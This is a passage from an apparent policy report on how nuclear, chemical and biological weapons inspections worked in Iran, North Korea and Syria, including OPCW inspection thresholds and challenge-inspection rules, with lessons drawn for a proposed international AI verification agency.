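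In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and to enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. In exchange, the other parties lifted sanctions. The Security Council asked the IAEA to verify these commitments for as long as they lasted, in a resolution reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Iran again applied the Additional Protocol. It also let inspectors monitor its uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so they had a chance of noticing material or machines on their way to a hidden plant.

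The negotiators also tried to fix two weaknesses in the ordinary procedure. If Iran kept inspectors out of a suspected undeclared site, the two sides had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by a vote of five if necessary, and Iran had three days to comply. The United States, the three European countries and the European Union could reach five votes without Russia or China.

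The other device, known as snapback, allowed a veto to restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Any participant could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking the deal. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a single permanent member could veto that vote.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran observed its limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Protocol and ended the extra monitoring, and the agency has not been able to check centrifuge production since. Iran started enriching uranium to 60% that April.

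### The 2025 finding and the attacks

The Board's next finding concerned much older work. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA followed up leads about undeclared sites, and in 2019 and 2020 its inspectors found particles of processed uranium at three of them. Iran never gave an explanation the agency could accept. Western officials think the particles may come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran denies having had such a programme.

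The finding did not concern Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which alarmed other governments most. After the 2015 deal broke down, this stock was not in itself a safeguards violation, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no upper limit on enrichment and Iran declared the material to the agency, whose inspectors measured most of it.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over the undeclared sites "constitutes non-compliance". Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement.

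Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 that set out procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. By then Britain, France and Germany had already triggered snapback, and UN sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China dispute that the snapback was valid. Iran took no steps to implement the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and formally ended it on 20 November, when the Board passed another critical resolution. Snapback restored the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections, as its designers intended, but it did nothing to bring inspectors back and probably made that harder.

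The Board, meanwhile, held five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 without reporting its finding to the Security Council, to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). At the last of these, the IAEA Board voted 21 to 3 to refer back to the finding and regret the lack of progress, but again put off the report. On 9 September 2026 it voted to report Iran, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which had supported the report in 2006, voted against this one and signed a joint statement with Iran that it had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because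 he expected Russia and China to block any further pressure at the Security Council. The threat of a report had also lost much of its force because the sanctions were already back.

### What inspectors lost

Safeguards depend on what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the location and amount of nuclear material. The agency estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that 60% material. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the 440.9 kg, if enriched further, would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's standard. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but cannot check, and it says it has no information on the current size or location of the whole stock.

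The June 2025 attacks affected seven facilities that had contained nuclear material and did not affect 13 others. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the bombing started just before inspectors were due to see it for the first time. The agency had to cancel the visit and still does not know exactly where the plant is. In February 2026 it noticed regular vehicle traffic in satellite pictures of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing, and Iran refused its request to look.

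Iran let inspectors into some undamaged sites after the first war. Those visits ended on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in early June. Later that month, after the United States and Iran had signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the fighting resumed, and Iran kept the bombed sites closed.

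This was still the position in November 2026, when Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). So a stock of highly enriched uranium that the agency would normally aim to check every month had gone unchecked for about 17 months. In a report on 13 November, the agency suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections and repeated that it could not rule out a diversion (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

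Safety may be only part of the reason Iran is refusing access to the bombed sites. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, says the attacks have made safe access "materially impossible". The four Western governments that sponsored the September resolution reply that the agency sees no technical obstacle. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has said inspectors can see the damaged sites only after the war has ended for good and the United States has met Iran's conditions.

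Even if Iran opened every site tomorrow, the agency would find it hard to re-establish how much enriched uranium and how many centrifuges Iran has. Suppose Iran handed over 400 kg of its uranium enriched to 60% and reported that the bombing had destroyed the other 40.9 kg, which is almost exactly one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to determine from rubble and contaminated soil whether the bombing had really destroyed it, which is much less accurate than weighing a sealed cylinder. The agency knows even less about the centrifuges, because it lost track of their number four years before the attacks.

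### Syria, and how long each case took

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. American officials said the following year that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found uranium particles that Syria had not declared. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, over Russian and Chinese opposition. The Council took no action, and the case stalled until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities agreed to let inspectors in.

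| Case | First evidence | From inspectors' samples to the finding | From the finding to the Board's report | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | IAEA samples, 1992 | Under a year | Same day | No; frozen from 1994 to 2002 |
| Iran's early enrichment work | Exile group, 2002 | About two years | Four months | Partly, by the 2015 deal |
| Iran's undeclared sites | Stolen archive, 2018 | Six years | 15 months | No |
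| Syria | Israeli and American intelligence, 2007–08 | Three years | Same day | Not until the government changed |

The laboratory work took months at most. Most of the remaining time went to arguments about access, the accused government's explanations, and diplomacy during which the Board preferred to wait. Waiting was sometimes reasonable. In 2003 it helped persuade Iran to suspend enrichment, whereas the Board referred North Korea's case to the Security Council on the day of the finding and got no better result.

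### Usable warning, or an invitation to attack

These cases can support the view that inspectors gave usable warning and governments failed to act on it. The Board knew about North Korea's extra plutonium 13 years before the first test, and it received regular figures for Iran's uranium until June 2025. The sponsors of the September 2026 resolution made a similar argument, telling the Board that Grossi and his team "have done their job" and that the Board should now do the same. One of those sponsors, the United States, had left the 2015 deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying with it.

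This view fits declared plants better than hidden ones. Exiles or intelligence services provided the first lead to Natanz, the Syrian reactor and North Korea's enrichment programme. Where inspectors got in, they confirmed and measured what was there. Governments also acted effectively on some warnings. North Korea's 1994 freeze lasted eight years, and the 2015 deal kept Iran's stock of enriched uranium small for more than three. Both agreements combined inspection with something the inspected state wanted, such as fuel oil or an end to sanctions.

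Agreement among the major powers mattered at least as much as the quality of the evidence. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran from 2006 because Russia and China went along with them, but in 2026 they would not. An AI agency that sent its findings to the same Council would have a worse problem, because the United States and China are home to most of the leading developers and each could veto action against itself. None of the six countries that the Board has found in non-compliance had a veto.

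The other reading is that inspection without enforcement invites unilateral force. Israel attacked Iran one day after the Board's finding, and the United States considered bombing Yongbyon while the Security Council hesitated over sanctions. But the finding probably helped Israel justify its attack more than it caused it. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, seven months before the finding, and Israel struck Syria before inspectors had reported anything. The cases do suggest that a government able to strike will not necessarily wait for a procedure it expects to end in a veto.

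Force achieved some of what the Council had not. The 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating, and in October 2026 Grossi said that he saw no sign of rebuilding. But the attacks also ended the inspections that other countries had relied on to know where the uranium was, and they may have made other governments warier of inspectors. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, complained that the bombed facilities had all been under IAEA supervision (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026). North Korea, which expelled its inspectors and built nuclear weapons, has not been bombed. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors could conclude that it would be safer to keep them out, although the two cases differ because North Korea also had artillery within range of Seoul,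 which helped to deter an attack long before it had a bomb.

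## Chemical weapons: plant inspections, the unused challenge inspection and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention differs from nuclear safeguards in two ways that matter for AI. It applies the same rules to every member, so the United States and Russia had to let inspectors into their weapons depots. It also lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

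Members had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watched. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both well past the original ten-year deadline. By then members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors now do most of their regular work at commercial chemical plants.

### A ban defined by purpose

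Many poisons have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The negotiators could not simply ban such chemicals, so Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or precursor used to make one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The definition also covers bombs and shells designed to release toxic chemicals, even when empty.

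Chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when it is put in a bomb. A new poison is also banned as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon, without any change to the treaty.

Inspectors cannot observe what people intend to do with a chemical, and they cannot visit every place that stores chlorine. The Convention therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and where inspectors may go. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the schedules, which can be out of date. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The schedules did not include Novichoks until June 2020, although the Convention already banned their use as weapons.

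The treaty binds only governments, so each member country has to apply the ban to people and companies through its own laws. It also has to set up a national authority that collects figures from companies and deals with inspectors. Chemical trade associations helped work out the inspection rules and mostly supported the treaty. The companies they represented also had a commercial reason to want their countries to join, because member countries may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

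### Which plants inspectors can visit

Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. A further category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. Many of these plants can switch between products, so in principle they could also make weapons.

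*Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the treaty's thresholds for Schedule 2. The other thresholds come from two other parts of the treaty on the same site, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, and from the UK government's guide for British firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

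| Class | Government must declare a site above | Routine inspection possible above | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Special rules for each type of facility | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
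| Other plants | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

All quantities are per year. For Schedule 2, they cover what a plant produces, processes or consumes, and for the last two classes, only what it produces.

Suppose a company makes ink with thiodiglycol, a solvent that a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step. Thiodiglycol is in the part of Schedule 2 with the highest thresholds, 1 tonne a year for declaration and 10 tonnes a year for inspection. In its first year the company's plant uses 600 kg, so the government does not have to declare the plant. In the second year it uses 6 tonnes, and the government has to give the OPCW the plant's address, owner and main activities, and the amount and purpose of the thiodiglycol. Inspectors still have no right to a routine visit.

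In the third year the plant uses 12 tonnes, which opens it to inspection. The rule covers the previous three calendar years as well as the next one, so the company cannot avoid inspectors by cutting back for a single year. If it goes back to 6 tonnes, the plant stays open to inspection through the sixth year.

At their first visit, the inspectors assess how much risk the plant poses. They consider the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities stored, the plant's capacity and how easily someone could convert it to make weapons. The OPCW uses this assessment to decide how often to return, and it must choose dates the company cannot predict. It can inspect the plant at most twice a year, but British Schedule 2 sites are inspected every three to four years on average, according to the UK government.

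Other plants get far fewer visits. For Schedule 3 sites and ordinary chemical plants, a computer makes a random choice, weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each site. If a country has declared N such sites, the annual limit on inspections at all of them together is

3 + 0.05 × N, or 20 if that is lower

The limit on annual inspections gives countries with the largest chemical industries the least coverage per site. A country with 40 sites can receive five inspections a year, or one every eight years for the average site. The limit stops rising once it reaches 20 inspections, at 340 sites, so a country with 1,000 sites can also receive only 20 a year, or one every 50 years for the average site.

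Roughly 5,000 industrial sites worldwide are open to inspection. In a typical year before the Covid-19 pandemic, inspectors made 241 visits: 11 to Schedule 1 facilities, 42 to Schedule 2 sites, 19 to Schedule 3 sites and 169 to other plants. They reached about one site in 20, so a government secretly making a nerve agent at an ordinary plant would run little risk of being caught by these visits in any one year.

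### A visit to the ink plant

The OPCW must notify the government at least 48 hours before its inspectors reach the ink plant. In Britain, the national authority telephones the company at once. Two to four inspectors usually come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. At the airport, British officials check their UN passports, written mandate and equipment, which travels in sealed bags. Two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down then accompany them to the plant.

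The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours on the site's layout, products and safety rules. The briefing matters because companies do not declare their manufacturing processes and the inspectors arrive knowing little about them. The inspectors may tour the site before agreeing on a plan with the company.

The inspectors have to check whether the declared figures are right, whether anyone has diverted thiodiglycol to a forbidden use, and whether the site contains any undeclared Schedule 1 chemical. They follow the thiodiglycol through the plant, from the delivery area and storage tanks through the pipes to the outside of the reaction vessels, and on to the waste treatment. They also look at control equipment and compare the declaration with the company's records. If the records show purchases of 12 tonnes but the ink produced accounts for only 9, they will ask about the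 difference. After the inspection, they have up to 24 hours to write a report.

These inspections are less exact than an annual accounting of plutonium. The OPCW does not seal every tank or account for every kilogram at a chemical plant, and doing so would make little sense for most industrial chemicals. An inspector is more likely to notice safety equipment or a reactor lined with costly corrosion-resistant metal at a plant that has no commercial need for either.

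### Managed access

The Convention's managed access rules, which protect commercial and military secrets, apply most fully during challenge inspections, but also at ordinary chemical plants. As the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* shows, the inspected state may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data
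- limit chemical analysis to whether particular listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose only a certain number or percentage of buildings to enter
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

The state must then make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it can lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty lets it hide things to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

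The limit on analysis relies on software in the inspectors' portable instrument. The instrument separates a sample into its components and compares each with a library of known chemicals. The software can hide everything except matches with the listed weapons chemicals, so inspectors learn whether sarin is present but not what is in the company's ink. They would also miss any agent that is not in the library.

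Limiting how many buildings inspectors may enter weakens an inspection more. If they may enter only five of 20 buildings, they have a one in four chance of picking the one with a hidden laboratory.

Switching off the computers at a chemical plant protects secrets without hiding the chemicals from inspectors. An AI agency would need different rules because its inspectors would visit data centres to examine the computers themselves.

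### Inspectors, training and money

Governments began preparing for these inspections long before the treaty took effect. In the late 1980s, during the negotiations, several governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants to see what inspectors could find out and which secrets they might learn. After the treaty was signed in January 1993, a preparatory commission in The Hague wrote manuals, chose equipment and planned the training.

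On 31 October 1996, Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the treaty, which started a 180-day countdown to its entry into force. The commission used this time to train more than 100 inspectors, mostly in courses that member governments provided. The trainees first studied the treaty, chemical weapons and safety, then specialised in areas such as munitions or chemical production, and finally practised at real sites. The first inspections took place in June 1997, within weeks of the treaty taking effect. An AI agency would struggle to begin inspections as quickly unless governments did similar preparation before its treaty took effect.

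The OPCW had around 200 inspectors when weapons destruction peaked in the 2000s, and little more than half as many by the early 2020s. Inspectors and other professional staff can normally serve no more than seven years in total. This limit brings in people with recent industrial experience and stops anyone from making a career of the job, but the organisation also loses knowledge when staff leave. Many of those who worked on Syria's stockpile in 2013 and 2014 would have reached the limit before the country opened up again in 2025. Members have sometimes allowed exceptions, particularly to keep experts on weapons destruction.

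The members approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, according to the OPCW's budget decision (2025). Compulsory contributions fund nearly all of the total. The decision specifies only an "adequate" number of inspectors, but it provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The Indian delegation to the OPCW, in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), supported the budget but urged the organisation to return to 241 inspections a year. It also praised the effort to keep spending level in cash terms, which means a cut after inflation.

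Thirty-two countries were behind with their contributions when the members adopted the budget. The organisation has also had to spend more on security. In 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack its network from a car park next door, and in 2021 demonstrators forced their way into its headquarters. For 2026, the members put €1.75 million into a fund for protecting its computer systems and buildings, four times the €438,000 they put into a new fund for work in Syria. They expect voluntary donations to pay for most of the Syrian work.

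Powerful members can also pressure the leadership. In April 2002 the members dismissed the first director-general, José Bustani, at the insistence of the United States, which had accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its contribution. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

### How a challenge inspection would work

A government that suspects a violation can start by asking questions. *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the article that gives a member ten days to answer another's request for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can have experts study the matter, but they may use only the information available. In October 2021, 45 members used the clarification procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei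 Navalny. Russia replied with questions of its own, and the procedure did not resolve the matter.

Any member may also request a challenge inspection at any time, without first seeking clarification. It sends the Council and the director-general a request that states the site, the suspected violation and the information behind its suspicion. The director-general has an hour to acknowledge the request and begins preparing for the inspection once the request is complete.

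A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours, which it can do only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. No country has a veto, whereas the IAEA needs a state's consent for a special inspection at an undeclared site.

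The team cannot include citizens of either country. The accuser may send an observer, who can stay in contact with its embassy and make recommendations to the team. The host can refuse a particular observer, but the refusal goes into the final report.

For an undeclared site, the slowest timetable that the rules allow is:

| Hours after the team lands | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 or more hours before | The director-general tells the state which site the team will inspect |
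| 12 | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
| 36 | The team reaches the boundary, watches the exits and can take air and soil samples |
| 108 | The state must let inspectors inside the boundary |
| Up to 84 hours more | The inspection takes place, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The state may have as little as 12 hours' notice that a team is coming, but up to five days before anyone gets inside. Declared plants have less time. While inspectors wait, they can check trucks leaving the site, within the limits of managed access, but they may not search people or private cars leaving it.

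Five days may not be enough to hide a chemical weapons plant. A British laboratory found traces of sarin in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq almost four years after an attack. An AI model would be easier to hide, since its developer could copy the weights to another country and delete the original well within five days.

The team must deliver a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. The Council then decides whether a violation has occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the accuser may have to pay some of the costs. If the Council finds a violation, it can recommend action to the conference of all members, which can suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and take the most serious cases to the UN Security Council.

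### Why no government has asked for one

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, as the UK government notes, although Britain and others have rehearsed them with the OPCW. Members have often accused each other of violations. For years the United States has said it cannot certify Russia's compliance. Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the treaty at the US base in Guantanamo Bay. In 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons, and imposed its own sanctions.

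Governments rarely explain why they have not requested a challenge inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. An accuser probably fears that inspectors would find nothing suspicious, which would let the accused claim that they had cleared it. This could happen even if the accusation were true, because the host would have several days to clean up. The accuser's intelligence can also be wrong, as the American case about Iraq's weapons in 2003 showed. The accuser would also have to reveal what it knows, which might expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities.

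A government that demands an inspection of a foreign military laboratory must also expect the accused to respond by requesting an inspection of one of its own. The United States is in an awkward position because a law it passed in 1998 allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exemption the treaty does not contain. Any other government could cite that law when it turned inspectors away.

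Less confrontational procedures are often available. After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited OPCW experts to take their own samples, and laboratories chosen by the organisation confirmed the British identification of the nerve agent. The tests did not establish who had made it. Britain blamed Russia and coordinated the expulsion of Russian diplomats, but did not ask to inspect the Russian sites where it suspected production. An inspection weeks later would probably have found little, since Russia had good reason to prepare for one.

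Disuse also makes the procedure harder to use. The first request would now be a major diplomatic event, whatever the evidence, and some officials and analysts have warned for years that an inspection no one ever requests will stop deterring violations. The procedure may still have deterred some violations, which would leave no record. The IAEA's special inspection has a very similar history, so it is hard to blame the disuse on the details of the Convention. MIRI's draft AI agreement also provides for challenge inspections, and MIRI would need a reason to expect governments to use them.

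### Syria's declared stockpile

On 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, during the country's civil war. The American government put the death toll at more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, then negotiated a deal to avert them. Syria joined the Convention on 14 September and promised to give up its chemical weapons.

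Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. A joint mission of the OPCW and the UN had removed the declared chemicals from the country by June 2014, and other governments and companies destroyed most of them abroad, some on an American ship in the Mediterranean. The OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013 for its work on chemical disarmament. A threat of force and Russian pressure had led Syria to give up its declared chemicals within a year, which no inspection procedure could have forced it to do.

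Syria's declaration was incomplete. A special team of OPCW experts began examining it in 2014 and over the years recorded 26 issues, such as traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had declared none. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, only seven have been resolved, and the other 19 may involve substantial quantities of chemicals and munitions. The OPCW knew almost from the beginning that something was missing, but President Bashar al-Assad's government decided which documents and witnesses the experts could see.

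A challenge inspection would have added little. In September 2013 the Executive Council had already given inspectors the right to visit any site that another member linked to Syria's programme, unless the director-general thought the visit unwarranted. The inspectors still had to know where to look, and they needed the government's cooperation to travel safely during the war.

### Who used the weapons

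The attacks continued, many of them with chlorine. Syria did not have to declare chlorine held for ordinary purposes, so destroying its declared stockpile did not remove the chlorine. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and blamed the government for about 98% of them.

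In April 2014 the director-general set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reports of such attacks. It could determine whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that the OPCW already has the staff and money to investigate alleged use and can send a team within 24 hours. Reaching the site often took much longer. After an attack killed more than 40 people in Douma on 7 April 2018, a team arrived in Damascus within a week but reached the site only on 21 April, partly because a UN security team had come under fire.

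In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, created a joint investigation with the OPCW to find out who was responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks. In October 2017 they concluded that the government had also used sarin that April in the town of Khan Shaykhun, where scores of people died. Laboratories had compared the sarin with samples of Syria's declared precursor, which the OPCW had kept from supervising the destruction of the stockpile, and found that both contained the same chemical markers of the Syrian production process.

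Russia rejected the investigators' methods, complaining among other things that they had not visited Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed an extension of their mandate in October 2017 and again in November, and the investigation ended. In February, Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over the chlorine attacks, although the Security Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria used chemical weapons again.

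Other governments then turned to the OPCW, where no one has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia said this went beyond the Convention and intruded on the Security Council's powers. The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. By January 2026 it had issued five reports, which attributed most of the seven attacks they covered to the Syrian air force.

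The team's report on Douma shows how such findings can be disputed. In 2019, the fact-finding mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers used chlorine. Leaked documents then showed that some OPCW staff disagreed, and Russia and Syria said that rebels had staged the scene. The identification team examined that claim and other explanations before concluding in 2023 that a government helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders. An AI agency that accused a powerful state should expect similar disputes and would need to preserve its evidence well enough to answer them.

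### The suspension and its limits

After the first attribution report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in those attacks and the places where it had made them. Syria did not comply, so in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote, stand for the Council and hold any office in the organisation. They had never punished a member this way before, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

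The attacks in that report took place in March 2017, four years before the suspension. The suspension was a mild penalty for a government that had survived air strikes and years of American and European sanctions, and Syria continued to withhold information. Isolation within the organisation may have mattered more to Russia. Russia has no permanent seat on the Executive Council, and in November 2023 it failed for the first time to win re-election.

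The OPCW only partly got around the Security Council veto. It could establish who had carried out an attack and take away a member country's vote in the OPCW, but only the Security Council could impose sanctions that bind every country.

### Access after Assad

The authorities that replaced Assad in December 2024 invited the chemical inspectors back too. The OPCW began visiting suspected sites in March 2025 and has had staff in the country continuously since that November. In April, the OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 undeclared places might have been involved in the weapons programme. Its staff had visited 20 of them, interviewed experts from the programme and collected 19 samples. Syria had also handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. At a rate of 20 places in 13 months, inspectors would need more than four years to visit the rest.

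According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, the teams and their Syrian escorts face significant risks in some of these places and may have to destroy some weapons where they find them. The Syrian delegate also listed mines and air strikes on suspected sites among the difficulties.

In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's representative said there were more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August, the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile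 purge* (2026). The bombs were empty, as Defence24 points out, but they were still chemical weapons under the treaty's definition.

The new government has good reasons to cooperate. It did not build the programme, its supporters were often the victims, and it wants normal relations with Western governments. The day before the vote in July, the United States announced it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libya and Romania were in a similar position when they opened their nuclear sites to the IAEA. Inspectors in Syria had the same legal rights and much the same instruments as before, but they learned more in the first 18 months after the change of government than in the previous ten years.

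The work is far from finished. In November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference that a team had just found more equipment that was probably for making or using chemical weapons. Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, said his government had by then handed over more than 100,000 pages, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

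## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, as the chemical treaty does, but it has no inspectors to send to a suspicious laboratory. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Article I forbids members ever to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans bombs and sprayers designed to deliver them. Other articles require members to destroy any weapons they have, help no one else get them, and enforce the ban at home.

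A drug company may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine, and an army may keep some to test its detectors. The treaty does not say how much is too much, and a limit in grams would mean little. The IAEA can keep accounts of plutonium because it doesn't multiply, but bacteria that double every hour turn one gram into about a kilogram in ten hours (2¹⁰ = 1,024), as long as food and space last. A government could destroy all but one vial of its stock and regrow the rest.

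The negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, and partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered germs too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### Consultations, complaints and declarations

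Under Article V, members promise to consult each other about any problem. They later agreed that any member could call a formal meeting to do so. Cuba called the first one in 1997, after accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. The chairman reported that the subject was too technically complex, and too much time had passed, to reach a definite conclusion.

Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, which can order an investigation unless a permanent member vetoes it. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but has to borrow them from governments. This power doesn't cover the secret development of biological weapons.

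Since 1987 members have also exchanged annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures. These cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons work. A record 113 members sent one in 2024, about 60% of the membership at the time. By 12 September 2025, 108 of 189 members had sent one for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). No one has the job of checking whether the declarations are true. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also criticises the lack of analysis and the restrictions on who may read many of the declarations.

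The support unit collects the declarations and organises meetings. In 2022 the members raised its staff from three to four. The BWC *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five officers and an intern from the unit.

### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

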